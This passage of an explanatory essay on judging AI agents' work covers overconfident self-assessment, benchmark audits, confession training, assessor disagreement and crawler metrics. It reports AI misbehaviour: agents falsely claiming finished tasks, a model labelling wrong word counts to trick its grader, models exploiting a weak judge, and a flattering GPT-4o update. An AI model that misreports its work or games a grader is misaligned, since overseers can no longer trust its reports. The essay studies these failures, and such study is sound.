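The squared error from the previous section shows how inaccurate these reports are. In the before and after rows of the table, the average error ranges from 0.26, for Claude looking for bugs, to 0.77, for Gemini before the work began. A reviewer that always answered 50% would have done better than all of them, with an error of 0.25 on every task whatever the outcome. One that always answered with each model's overall success rate would have done better still, with average errors of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude.

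In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tracked the confidence of five OpenAI and five Claude models during longer tasks. They gave the models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an earlier benchmark of the same kind, with a limit of 70 actions per task. After each action, the model estimated its chance of success. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

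The other study found the opposite for Claude. One plausible reason is that in one study a model estimated its own chances in the middle of a job, while in the other a fresh copy answered after reading the record of the job, with instructions that included looking for signs of confusion. But the tasks and the Claude models also differed, so the two studies can't show whether this explains the result.

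The third experiment gave more encouraging results on how well the estimates separated passes from failures. Four of the ten models did this significantly better after submitting their answers than after the first step. The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on those they failed, so their estimates were most useful for telling the two apart early in the run. Later, their confidence on the failed tasks caught up. Several Sonnet models regained much of their ability to tell passes from failures when the researchers asked them to reflect on their submitted answers. To the researchers' surprise, reasoning models did no better than the others.

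The SWE-bench Pro reviewers could not see the test results, and a plausible patch can look the same whether or not it works, so it is not surprising that they struggled to tell working patches from broken ones. Missing information explains their high estimates less well, because an agent that knew nothing about a patch but had a realistic view of its own record would give a low number. Those reviewers had no record to consult, but the models in the contract experiment did and were still too optimistic, which looks like persistent honest error. Gemini's average forecast of 99% is harder to interpret. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that the model is reluctant to express uncertainty. If so, the number would reflect a habit of speech rather than an estimate, but the experiment's design cannot distinguish between the two.

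The difficulty of the tasks may also have increased the agents' overestimates. Agents that fail two thirds of their tasks are in a similar position to Moore and Healy's students, who also overestimated their scores after a hard quiz. However, Barkan and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues (2025), who found that language models' calibration (how well their stated confidence matches their actual success) depends less on difficulty than people's does. They also cite Cash and colleagues (2025), who found that models judged their own answers to trivia and picture questions about as well as people did, or better. But people judge their own performance poorly, and the models' errors are still large.

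All of these models are at least a generation old. Neither study found a general trend from which to extrapolate to newer ones, apart from the improvement within the Claude family on short tasks.

### Looking for bugs

The last review in the table differs from the ordinary one only in its instructions, which tell the reviewer to look for problems in the patch before giving a probability. Kaddour and colleagues found that this lowered the estimates for all three models. One patch that failed was supposed to make a new identifier appear in search results on Open Library, an online book catalogue. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further, found that a later step would still drop the identifier, and gave it 25%.

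When most patches fail, a lower estimate is usually closer to the truth, even if the reviewer has learned nothing. The researchers therefore checked whether confidence fell further for bad patches than for good ones. GPT's confidence fell by 12 points on failures and 11 on successes, so the instruction lowered its estimates overall but barely helped separate bad patches from good ones. Rescaling the ordinary estimates using past results worked better, cutting the average gap between GPT's stated confidence and its actual success from 42 points to 1. However, rescaling doesn't change how the patches rank, so the corrected estimates are hardly better for choosing which ones to trust.

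Claude's confidence fell by 16 points on failures and 8 on successes, while Gemini's fell by 18 and 5. Because the drops were larger on failures, both reviewers seem to have found real faults, although neither difference is statistically significant on this sample. Searching for bugs also cost more than twice as much, at 52 cents per task compared with 23.

A second opinion from a different company's model added very little when both models were optimistic. Before the work began, all three models made the same pass-or-fail prediction in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the models looked for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

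### False claims of completion

Agents at work more often say that they have finished a task than estimate the probability that they succeeded. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an exercise in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, file systems, a command line, and memory that persisted between conversations. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system showed that it had not.

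Like the cleaner who says a dirty floor is clean, these agents reported success when inspecting the system showed otherwise. The study was exploratory and presents eleven case studies, so it shows that false claims happen in realistic conditions but not how often. It also can't tell us the cause from the mismatch alone. The agent may have honestly but wrongly assumed that a command had worked, or training may have taught it to say "done" because that answer was rewarded.

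In an example from OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a model was asked to write a letter in the voice of a chef trying a new sport, alternating between sentences of 12 and 18 words. In its private reasoning, the model wrote that exact counts were hard to guarantee and that it should approximate. It then put a number after each sentence, as if it had counted. In the published text, the first sentence is labeled 12 but has 11 words, and the third is also labeled 12 but has 20.

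OpenAI interprets the labels as an attempt to trick the program that grades the answer. The model may not have known that the third sentence was eight words over, but its private reasoning shows that it knew the counts might be wrong, and the labels hide that. This is closer to misreporting than anything in the confidence studies, though a reader who saw only the letter would take it for bad counting.

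### Models that grade their own work

Developers often use a language model to grade the output of language models, and sometimes a model grades its own. If a model favours its own work, that bias could inflate its self-assessment even if it hasn't misjudged how hard the task was.

Kaddour and colleagues tested whether models favor their own patches, using a small sample of 25. GPT's confidence averaged 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, which the researchers count as self-preference. But Gemini's confidence averaged 72% for its own patches and 91% for GPT's. Both models rated GPT's patches higher, by 23 and 19 points, and GPT did have the higher success rate on the full set of tasks, 35% against 22%. The gap may therefore have more to do with the quality of the patches, or how convincing they look, than with self-preference. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches,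 and the researchers reasonably conclude that self-preference cannot explain the overconfidence.

To tell favouritism from a real difference in quality, a study needs another way to establish which answer is better. Kaddour and colleagues cite a study by Chen and colleagues (2025) that had one, and it found that models sometimes preferred their own answer even when it was objectively worse. They also cite Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025), who found that models also favour other models from the same family. Having another model from the same family do the grading therefore does not make it independent.

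A much larger case of self-grading appears in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic, the company behind Claude, published in September 2026. It introduced an index of how much of Anthropic's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does it with no human involvement. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person oversees it.

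Anthropic classified 26% of the measured work in August as led by Claude and none as fully autonomous. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives a starting point of below 1% in February, while Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% in March.

IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, describes the rating method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 items, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

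This is self-report in two ways, since a company describes its own work and a model describes the work of its own model family. It has some safeguards that a bare claim lacks. The raters worked from records and used a scale that someone else had designed, and investigating was separate from grading. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

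More than 90% of the work already involved Claude as at least a collaborator, so a slightly generous grader could move many tasks from "collaborating" to "leading", and a strict one could do the reverse. If the same grader applied the same standard every month, the reported rise is more believable than the level in any one month. The self-preference comparison doesn't show the direction of any bias, because Claude was not among its judges. The index also measures how much of the work Claude did rather than how well Claude did it.

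METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is closer to an outside check, for which METR's researchers saw internal data and interviewed staff. They concluded that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of their conclusions matched his own, and that in METR's view AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself. The index likewise shows no fully autonomous work.

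It does not confirm the 26%, because the speed of development and the share of work that Claude leads are different quantities. Outsiders also have to take much of the assessment on trust. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help other developers go faster. Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators work permanently inside the company to monitor figures like these.

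### Training models to confess

Better instructions can make a reviewer more careful, but they don't change what training rewarded. In December 2025 OpenAI described an attempt to change what training rewards. It trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its main answer, on request, with a second output called a "confession". In it, the model lists the stated and implied instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer satisfied each one, and reports any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

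A separate reward model, a program that scores outputs during training, grades the confession for honesty and completeness. That score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that honestly confesses to misconduct is rewarded for the confession and keeps whatever reward the misconduct earned. In the previous section's example, an agent with a bonus for claiming success did best by inflating its report. Confession training is an attempt to set that bonus to zero. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quotes four OpenAI researchers who compare the confession to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in.

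For example, in its confession about the chef's letter, the model admitted that it had tried and failed to alternate the sentence lengths, and that the first sentence did not seem to have 12 words. The false labels in its answer might have earned it a reward, but repeating them in the confession could not.

The reward model usually cannot determine whether the answer broke a rule. If it could, the trainers could penalise the violation directly. Instead, it rewards an account that is structured and backed by evidence, and OpenAI assumes that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a coherent story. The researchers tested this by training a model with a weak judge that it could fool, using the same judge for answers and confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, whose scores from the judge rose while their scores from a stronger evaluator fell. Over the same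 period its confessions became more accurate, until it was admitting nearly every failure to comply. Confessing was apparently the easiest way to score well, even with a judge that could be fooled.

OpenAI reports that, on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. As worded, this is a share of all responses, not of violations. If the model broke its instructions in half of its responses, it failed to confess to about 9% of the violations. If it did so in only a tenth, it failed to confess to 44%. The first case is more likely, since the tests were meant to provoke violations and OpenAI describes the model as very likely to confess when it misbehaves. OpenAI also built the method it was testing, and it calls the experiment a limited proof of concept. Still, confessions seem to contain information that the model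 sometimes conceals in its main answer, even when it answers without any private reasoning for an observer to read.

Other researchers have trained models to be candid in different ways. *Self-Report Fine-Tuning*, by Li and colleagues (2025), taught models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the models then also admitted hidden aims in adversarial tests, which suggests that honesty about small things can spread to larger ones. *Split Personality Training* uses a small add-on set of weights, trained to report honestly and switched off while the model does its work. Training these weights therefore cannot change how the model performs the task. Confession training adjusts the same weights that produce the answers, so it could in principle make those answers worse.

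A confession does not prevent misbehaviour, and it cannot reveal a failure that the model hasn't detected. OpenAI found that almost all the missed violations came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not detected its own mistake. This suggests that confessions help most with misreporting and little with inability or honest error, which seem to be the larger problem in the confidence studies. For example, a confession would probably not have revealed the error of the reviewer that gave the failed dark-mode patch 82%.

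## Is a measure set by an outside judge objective?

An agent cannot report a failure it has not noticed, so someone else has to check for it. Russell and Norvig's solution was an objective measure "imposed by some authority", where "objective" means only that the authority is not the agent. Most people also expect an objective measure to lead two competent judges to the same verdict, and to assess the thing they care about.

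### Independence, agreement and validity

A measure is independent if the agent cannot decide its own score. It has agreement if judges scoring the same performance give it the same score. It is valid if the score rises and falls with how well the agent achieves what the person who set the measure wants.

Suppose a householder pays an inspector to photograph the floor from the doorway and count the crumbs in the picture. The cleaner has no say in the result, and any two inspectors would report nearly the same count, but the count misses the dirt behind the sofa. If the householder instead asks five friends how clean the room feels, they are just as independent of the cleaner and will probably disagree, yet their average may better reflect what she wants. A patient rating her own pain is not an independent judge, but no doctor has a more valid measure of it.

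Agreement is the easiest of these to check, because it takes only a second judge. To check validity, the householder needs another way to find out whether the floor is clean, and if she had an easy one she would already be using it as the measure. Researchers therefore often report agreement when readers would rather know about validity. But judges can agree and still be wrong. The three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested, for example, usually made the same forecast before starting a task, and the shared forecast was usually wrong.

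### When is a page relevant?

Researchers who build search systems have studied disagreement between judges for decades. To score a system, someone has to decide which of the pages it returned are relevant, which can mean either that a page is about the topic of the query or that it helps the person who typed it. Someone who searches for "vacuum cleaner loses suction" may get ten pages that all advise cleaning the filter. All ten are on topic, but none helps if she has already cleaned the filter, and she needs only one if she hasn't.

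An assessor who has never met the user can judge whether a result is on topic but can only guess whether it is useful to her. A search company that wants its assessors to agree will therefore be tempted to ask them only about the topic, which makes the scores more consistent but a worse measure of what the user wanted.

Assessors disagree a good deal even about whether a document is on topic. The best-known figures come from TREC, a series of workshops run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where research groups test their systems on shared documents and queries. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000), Voorhees compared several assessors' judgements of the same documents. She measured overlap, the number of documents that both assessors called relevant divided by the number that at least one of them did. On the TREC-4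 collection, the overlap between assessors ranged from 0.42 to 0.49. If two assessors each picked out 100 documents, they would have 59 in common at the low end of that range and 66 at the high end.

Disagreement between assessors does little harm to comparisons between systems, even though it changes their scores. Voorhees (1998) ranked the same search systems using different sets of judgements and found that the rankings correlated very highly. Suppose a strict assessor accepts four of the ten pages that one system returns and three of the ten from its rival, while a lenient assessor accepts seven and five. Their scores differ, but both assessors rank the first system higher. Lecture slides from NIST conclude that the absolute score has no meaning by itself, since it changes with the assessor, but that the comparison almost always comes out the same.

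The comparison is reliable only if the assessors' differences are unrelated to the differences between the systems. If one assessor likes long pages and one system tends to return them, changing the assessor could change which system scores higher. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) repeated the earlier agreement studies on a newer TREC collection. The rankings were again stable, although some systems scored markedly worse under the new judgements.

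Stable rankings also don't show that a system is useful. If every assessor judges only whether a result is on topic, they will all give full marks to the system that returns ten versions of the filter advice.

### Tests that mark right answers wrong

A fixed test still depends on the opinion of whoever wrote it, though this is easy to miss because a program that runs the test returns the same verdict every time. In 2026, reviewers re-examined three of the best-known tests of AI systems and found faults in a large part of each.

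Two of them are the coding benchmarks from the confidence studies, SWE-bench Verified and its successor, SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks come from changes that programmers made to open-source projects. The agent gets the old code and a description of the problem, and it passes if its version satisfies hidden tests, most taken from the programmers' fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of SWE-bench Pro. The third test, FrontierMath, consists of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Its maker, Epoch AI, published a corrected version in June and documents it in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

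| Test | What reviewers examined | Faulty items | Effect of the faults on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 tasks, which OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts | 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks | Too low where tests reject correct work; separately, too high where models saw the solutions in training |
| SWE-bench Pro | All 731 public tasks with an automatic filter, then 286 flagged tasks in depth | 200 according to AI agents supervised by researchers, 249 according to engineers | Too low where tests are too strict, too high where they miss incomplete fixes |
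| FrontierMath | The full set of 350 problems | 147, of which Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12 | Mostly too low |

The most common fault in SWE-bench Verified was a test that required a detail missing from the task description. One task, from the code-checking tool pylint, was to add support for Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that gives the function another name crashes before the tests can run. In another task, the programmers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three even though the description covers only one.

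To screen out such tasks, three experts had independently reviewed each problem before it entered the benchmark. At least 82 remained, or 16% of the 500. A perfect programmer who failed all of them would score 84%, and the best published result at the time was 80.9%.

Some models still passed tasks that looked impossible, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. On one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not ask for, and the model's private reasoning shows it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. When OpenAI probed models from three companies, all of them could reproduce parts of some original problems or fixes. The same test can therefore score a capable model too low if it has not seen the material before, and score a model too high if it has memorized it.

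The auditors examined only tasks that a strong model had often failed. Tests that reject correct work will be concentrated among those tasks, so the 59.4% figure is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. Tests that accept wrong answers would mostly be among the tasks the model passed, which the auditors did not examine.

The SWE-bench Pro audit, which screened every task, did find such tests. Engineers named low test coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. A model can still pass a broken task. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, but the agents judged only 72.6% to be sound and the engineers only 65.9%. That model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count and 105 by the engineers' count. It may have guessed the hidden requirement, remembered the original fix or handed in incomplete work that still passed the tests.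 OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

OpenAI's own models take these tests, so the company has something to gain from finding them too strict. An independent audit of the whole set, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, makes OpenAI's finding easier to believe. The audit put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%, which is lower than OpenAI's figure, but it does not count tests that are too lenient.

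The audit also affects the evidence on overconfident agents, because Kaddour and colleagues took their 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and counted a patch as correct only if it passed the hidden tests. Suppose 30 of those tasks were broken and, at the extreme, the tests rejected a working patch from each agent on all 30. GPT's success rate would then rise to 65%, Gemini's to 52% and Claude's to 57%. Their average confidence in the ordinary reviews afterwards was 73%, 77% and 61%, so all three would still be overconfident, Claude only slightly. Faulty tests probably explain part of the gap. The failed dark-mode patch may be an example, since its reviewer had warned beforehand about the exact name of an internal setting.

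FrontierMath had more careful reviewers than most tests, but both rounds of human review missed most of the errors. Mathematicians checked every problem, and Epoch AI then had a random sample checked again. The second reviewers mostly agreed with the first, finding errors in about one problem in 20. Later, in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed 10% to be safe. It then had AI systems help with the review. By May 2026 they had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, and the final figure was 42%.

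Corrections in January had already shown how such errors happen. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records one problem with a faulty grader. After Epoch AI fixed the grader, it found that five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had solved the problem. Another error was in the wording of a practice problem. Several models had correctly answered the question as written, but presumably lost the point because the answer key was for the question the author had meant to ask.

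*FrontierMath v2* (2026), by the consultancy Digital Applied, relays Epoch AI's report that model rankings stayed similar after the June correction while scores rose across the board. It adds that GPT-5.5 went from about 35% to 72.5% on the hardest tier, and attributes most of the rise to the corrections. The corrections can hardly explain all of it. Of the old tier's 48 unpublished problems, 35% is 17. Epoch AI removed seven problems and corrected twelve. Even if the model had failed all twelve before and solved all twelve afterwards, it would have reached 29 out of 41, or 71%. Chance or a difference in how the two runs were set up probably accounts for some of the gain.

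### Judges who read the answer

No program can yet mark an ordinary mathematical proof, an essay or a conversation against an answer key, so somebody has to read and judge it. Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026) describes a test of research-level mathematics in which mathematicians referee AI solutions to ten new problems without knowing who produced them. They rate each solution as essentially flawless, publishable with minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. Mathematicians already use much the same scale to decide what to publish, so the measure is probably closer to what they want than any answer key.

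Even here, the headline number depends on whether a reader counts a proof that needs a small repair as a success. Two journalists reported the same refereeing differently. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, gave the best model 6 out of 10, while Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, wrote that it got "six or seven" basically right.

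Models can also act as judges, at much lower cost. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, AI agents and human engineers examined the same flagged tasks. The engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' in 74% of the fault categories that the agents had identified. The engineers called more tasks broken and more often found several faults in one task. They could also consult the automatic analysis after forming a first opinion, which may have moved some of their final answers towards it. The 74% measures agreement and does not show whether either side's judgements were valid.

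A developer can reduce the effect of random disagreement between raters by hiring more of them and averaging their scores. Averaging does not remove a bias they share. If a thousand raters all prefer longer or friendlier answers, their average score will be very precise, but it will still reward length or friendliness.

Two episodes from the spring of 2025 show this happening with ordinary users as judges. On the website LMArena, visitors read two anonymous answers side by side and vote for the better one. Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversation, and it took second place. LMArena then published a sample of the votes, in which visitors often preferred long, chatty answers full of emoji, and acknowledged that style and tone had been an important factor. The version Meta released to the public ranked far lower when LMArena added it.

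In the same month, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI said that its training had given new weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' judgment and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

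The users were independent of the model and broadly agreed with one another, but they were judging whether they liked an answer, while OpenAI wanted to know whether it was good for them. Using a model as the judge does not necessarily avoid this problem. Developers often train such judges to predict human ratings, and a judge that predicts them well will reproduce whatever the raters had in common. It may also add other biases, such as favouring answers from its own family of models.

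### What a supervisor's opinion can repair

Economists who study pay have an argument for keeping opinion in the measure, despite the appeal of numbers that anybody can verify. In *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994) consider a firm that can reward an employee in two ways. It can pay her according to a number, which a court could check but which measures her work imperfectly, or it can promise her a bonus that depends on a supervisor's opinion, which no court could check.

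A simplified version of their model shows what each is worth. Each period, the employee chooses an effort a, which is also her chance of producing something worth 1 to the firm. Effort costs her a². The net value, a − a², reaches its maximum of 0.25 when a is 0.5.

The firm's measure registers a success with probability μa. μ is 0.5 on half of all days and 1.5 on the other half. The employee knows which kind of day it is, but the firm does not. For example, she might answer customers' technical questions while the firm counts the tickets she closes. On some days the questions are quick and she closes tickets easily, and on others she does equally valuable work that barely raises the count.

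If the firm pays β for each success that the number registers, she maximises μaβ − a² and chooses

a = μβ/2

The firm does best by setting β at 0.8. She then puts in an effort of 0.2 on the days when the number understates her work and 0.6 on the days when it overstates it. The number is right on average, but she puts her effort into the wrong days. The average net value is 0.20.

Now suppose a supervisor can see what the employee really contributed, and the firm pays a bonus of 1 whenever the supervisor judges that she succeeded. The employee chooses an effort of 0.5 every day and the net value is 0.25, which recovers all the value lost under the numerical measure. Similar judgment would work for the pylint task, where an engineer reading a solution could see that it does the job under a different function name.

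The trouble is that the firm can cheat. When the bonus falls due, it can save 1 by claiming that the work was poor, and no court can say otherwise. If it does, the employee will never believe such a promise again, and the firm has to fall back on the number. Assume that it sets her salary so that it keeps the whole net value for itself. Cheating then costs it 0.05 in every later period. At an interest rate of r per period, this stream of losses is worth 0.05/r today, so the promise is credible only if

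0.05/r ≥ 1

which requires an interest rate of 5% or less. If the firm had no number to fall back on, cheating would cost it 0.25 per period, and its promise would be credible at rates up to 25%.

An extra measure can therefore make a firm poorer. At an interest rate of 15%, a firm without the number can make a believable promise and earn 0.25 per period. A firm with the number cannot, because at rates above 10% even a very small opinion-based bonus fails the same test, so it earns 0.20. Baker and colleagues prove more generally that a good enough verifiable measure can make every promise based on opinion unworkable, including promises that would have given the best possible outcome.

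A better number can also have the opposite effect. Suppose the firm could not stay in business using the number alone, so that cheating would end the relationship altogether. Improving the number then makes the relationship more valuable, which gives the firm more to lose by cheating. Baker and colleagues show that the best contract may then give more weight to opinion. *Performance Measure Congruity* extends their model to employees with several tasks and again finds that subjective rewards are not always credible.

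One practical answer is a bonus pool, in which the employer commits in advance to paying a group a fixed total and uses its opinion only to divide the money. The employer saves no money by rating everyone low, so employees have less reason to distrust its ratings, although they may still suspect favouritism. Credibility matters mainly when the agents are people, because a program does not resign or stop trying when it is scored unfairly. Its developer still has to worry that the judge's standard will drift.

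### What independence buys

An independent judge helps most when the agent has a strong reason to claim success and a reader cannot easily tell whether the claim is true. This was the case with the first batch of First Proof problems, in February 2026. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that when the organisers tested leading AI systems, the models produced confident-sounding proofs of all ten problems, and two held up under expert review. OpenAI also tried the problems with an unreleased model. After consulting experts, it first said that at least five of its proofs were probably correct, then raised the number to at least six. Outside mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of the six.

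An outside score can expose a discrepancy without explaining it. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath. The following April, Epoch AI measured about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* points out that the first figure came from a pre-release version of the model and that the set of problems changed between the two tests, so the gap does not prove that OpenAI exaggerated.

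Two independent judges can also differ because they run the same test differently. Each has to choose a set-up, and no set-up is neutral. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* summarises an analysis in which Epoch AI varied the set-up and kept the model fixed. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, one model scored from 74% to 80%. On SWE-bench Verified, replacing only the software that lets a model use tools changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Differences this large can easily exceed the gap between two competing models.

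An outside judge may also be only partly independent. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, but OpenAI paid for it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions and could see the problems and solutions for all but 50 of them. Epoch AI can check whether this access helped an OpenAI model by comparing its results on the material OpenAI had with its results on the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro. On the easier tiers, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. Neither difference is statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions, so there is no sign that access helped. However, the hardest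 tier has only 48 problems, so the comparison could have missed a moderate advantage.

An outside judge therefore takes away the agent's easiest way to raise its score, which is to change the verdict. This helps a great deal when the alternative is to trust ten confident proofs of which two are right. But outside judges can still be incompetent or share a mistake. Independent experts had reviewed all of the 42% of FrontierMath problems that had errors. Independence also doesn't settle what the judge should count. An assessor with no connection to the search company still has to decide whether the tenth page about the filter deserves a point.

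## What happens when a web crawler is scored by hits, relevant hits or ratios?

After an assessor decides which pages deserve a point, someone still has to combine thousands of those decisions into a score. For web crawlers that collect pages on one subject, counting hits, counting relevant hits and dividing one count by another could each rank a different crawler first, even if assessors never disagreed about relevance.

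### How a topical crawler works

A web crawler is a program that downloads pages and follows the links in them to find more. Dyer's lecture notes, *Intelligent Agents*, give the crawler as an example of an agent. It perceives web pages, acts by following links and matching patterns, and has the goal of collecting information on a subject.

Pant, Srinivasan and Menczer describe the basic loop in *Crawling the Web*. The crawler keeps a list of addresses to visit, called the frontier, which starts with a few pages called seeds. It takes an address from the list, fetches the page, extracts the links, and adds any new ones to the list. With about seven links per page, a crawl of 10,000 pages leaves around 60,000 addresses still to visit, so the crawler has to choose which links to follow.

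A breadth-first crawler follows links in the order it found them. A best-first crawler scores each link by how closely the page containing it matches the subject, and follows the highest-scoring link next. But the home page of a mathematics department may never mention numerical analysis, even though papers on it are two links away, so a best-first crawler looking for those papers may never follow the links that lead to them.

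### Four crawlers and 400 pages

The following example is invented. Suppose the web contains exactly 400 pages about repairing vacuum cleaners, and four crawlers set out to collect them.

Crawler A fetches 10,000 pages and returns 4,000 as hits, of which 200 are relevant. Crawler B chooses its links more carefully. It fetches 1,000 pages and returns 200 hits, of which 150 are relevant. Crawler C fetches one page, which happens to be relevant, returns it and stops. Crawler D finds a relevant page that a badly built site serves at 2,000 addresses, and it fetches and returns all 2,000 copies.

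Precision is the share of hits that are relevant. Harvest rate is the number of relevant pages found divided by the number of pages fetched, whether or not the crawler returned them. Recall is the share of the 400 relevant pages that the crawler found. F1 combines precision P and recall R by taking their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Net value adds v, the worth of a page to the user, for each different relevant page and subtracts c for each fetch. Where the table says "copies excluded", only the first copy of a page counts as relevant, but the others still count as hits and fetches. Recall, F1 and net value also exclude copies.

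| Measure | A | B | C | D | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages fetched | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 | |
| Hits | 4,000 | 200 | 1 | 2,000 | A |
| Relevant hits, copies counted | 200 | 150 | 1 | 2,000 | D |
| Relevant hits, copies excluded | 200 | 150 | 1 | 1 | A |
| Precision, copies counted | 0.05 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | C and D |
| Precision, copies excluded | 0.05 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.0005 | C |
| Harvest rate, copies counted | 0.02 | 0.15 | 1 | 1 | C and D |
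| Harvest rate, copies excluded | 0.02 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.0005 | C |
| Recall | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | A |
| F1 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.001 | B |
| Net value | 200v − 10,000c | 150v − 1,000c | v − c | v − 2,000c | Depends on v and c |

### Counts reward volume

Crawler A wins on hits, although 3,800 of its 4,000 hits are about something else. It could score even higher by returning all 10,000 pages it fetched, which would take no extra work and find the user no more pages about vacuum cleaners.

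Counting only relevant hits makes this padding useless, but D then wins with its 2,000 copies. Its total is five times the number of relevant pages that exist, which should make an observer suspicious. On the open web, nobody would know that only 400 exist, so the same total might look excellent.

With copies excluded, A wins again, with 50 more useful pages than B. But the count does not reflect that A fetched ten times as many pages, or that the user must pick out the useful ones from results in which 19 out of 20 pages are wrong.

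Although recall is a ratio, it ranks the crawlers exactly as a count of the different relevant pages each one returns would, because its denominator, the number of relevant pages that exist, is 400 for every crawler. A crawler that returned the entire web would have a recall of 1.

### Ratios reward doing little

C has perfect precision and a perfect harvest rate after finding one relevant page. Continuing cannot improve either ratio, because another relevant page would leave both at 1 and an irrelevant hit would lower them.

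A less extreme crawler has the same problem. After 1,000 fetches, B's harvest rate is 0.15. If its best remaining link has a 10% chance of leading to a relevant page, following it lowers the expected harvest rate, so a crawler that maximises harvest rate would stop. The user should want it to continue if a relevant page is worth more than ten fetches. In terms of net value, a link with a chance p of leading to a relevant page is worth following whenever pv is greater than c, however well the crawler has done so far.

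Stopping early, as C does, is one way to keep the denominator small. B could return only the ten hits it was surest of, which would probably raise its precision even though it had found nothing new. A crawler could raise its harvest rate by reading the first few lines of each page, abandoning unpromising pages and leaving them out of its log of fetches. Anyone who scores a ratio has to check both the numerator and the denominator, and control what counts as a hit or a fetch.

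F1 handles C quite well. C has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.0025, so the ordinary average of the two is 0.501, well ahead of A's 0.275 and not far behind B's 0.563. F1 uses the harmonic mean instead, which stays close to the smaller number, so C gets just 0.005. A crawler therefore needs both good precision and good recall to get a high F1.

But F1 ignores the number of pages fetched. If B had needed a million fetches to find the same 200 hits, its F1 would still be 0.5. F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not suit the user. A lawyer who must not miss a document would probably accept far more irrelevant hits than someone looking for a repair guide.

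### What is a page worth?

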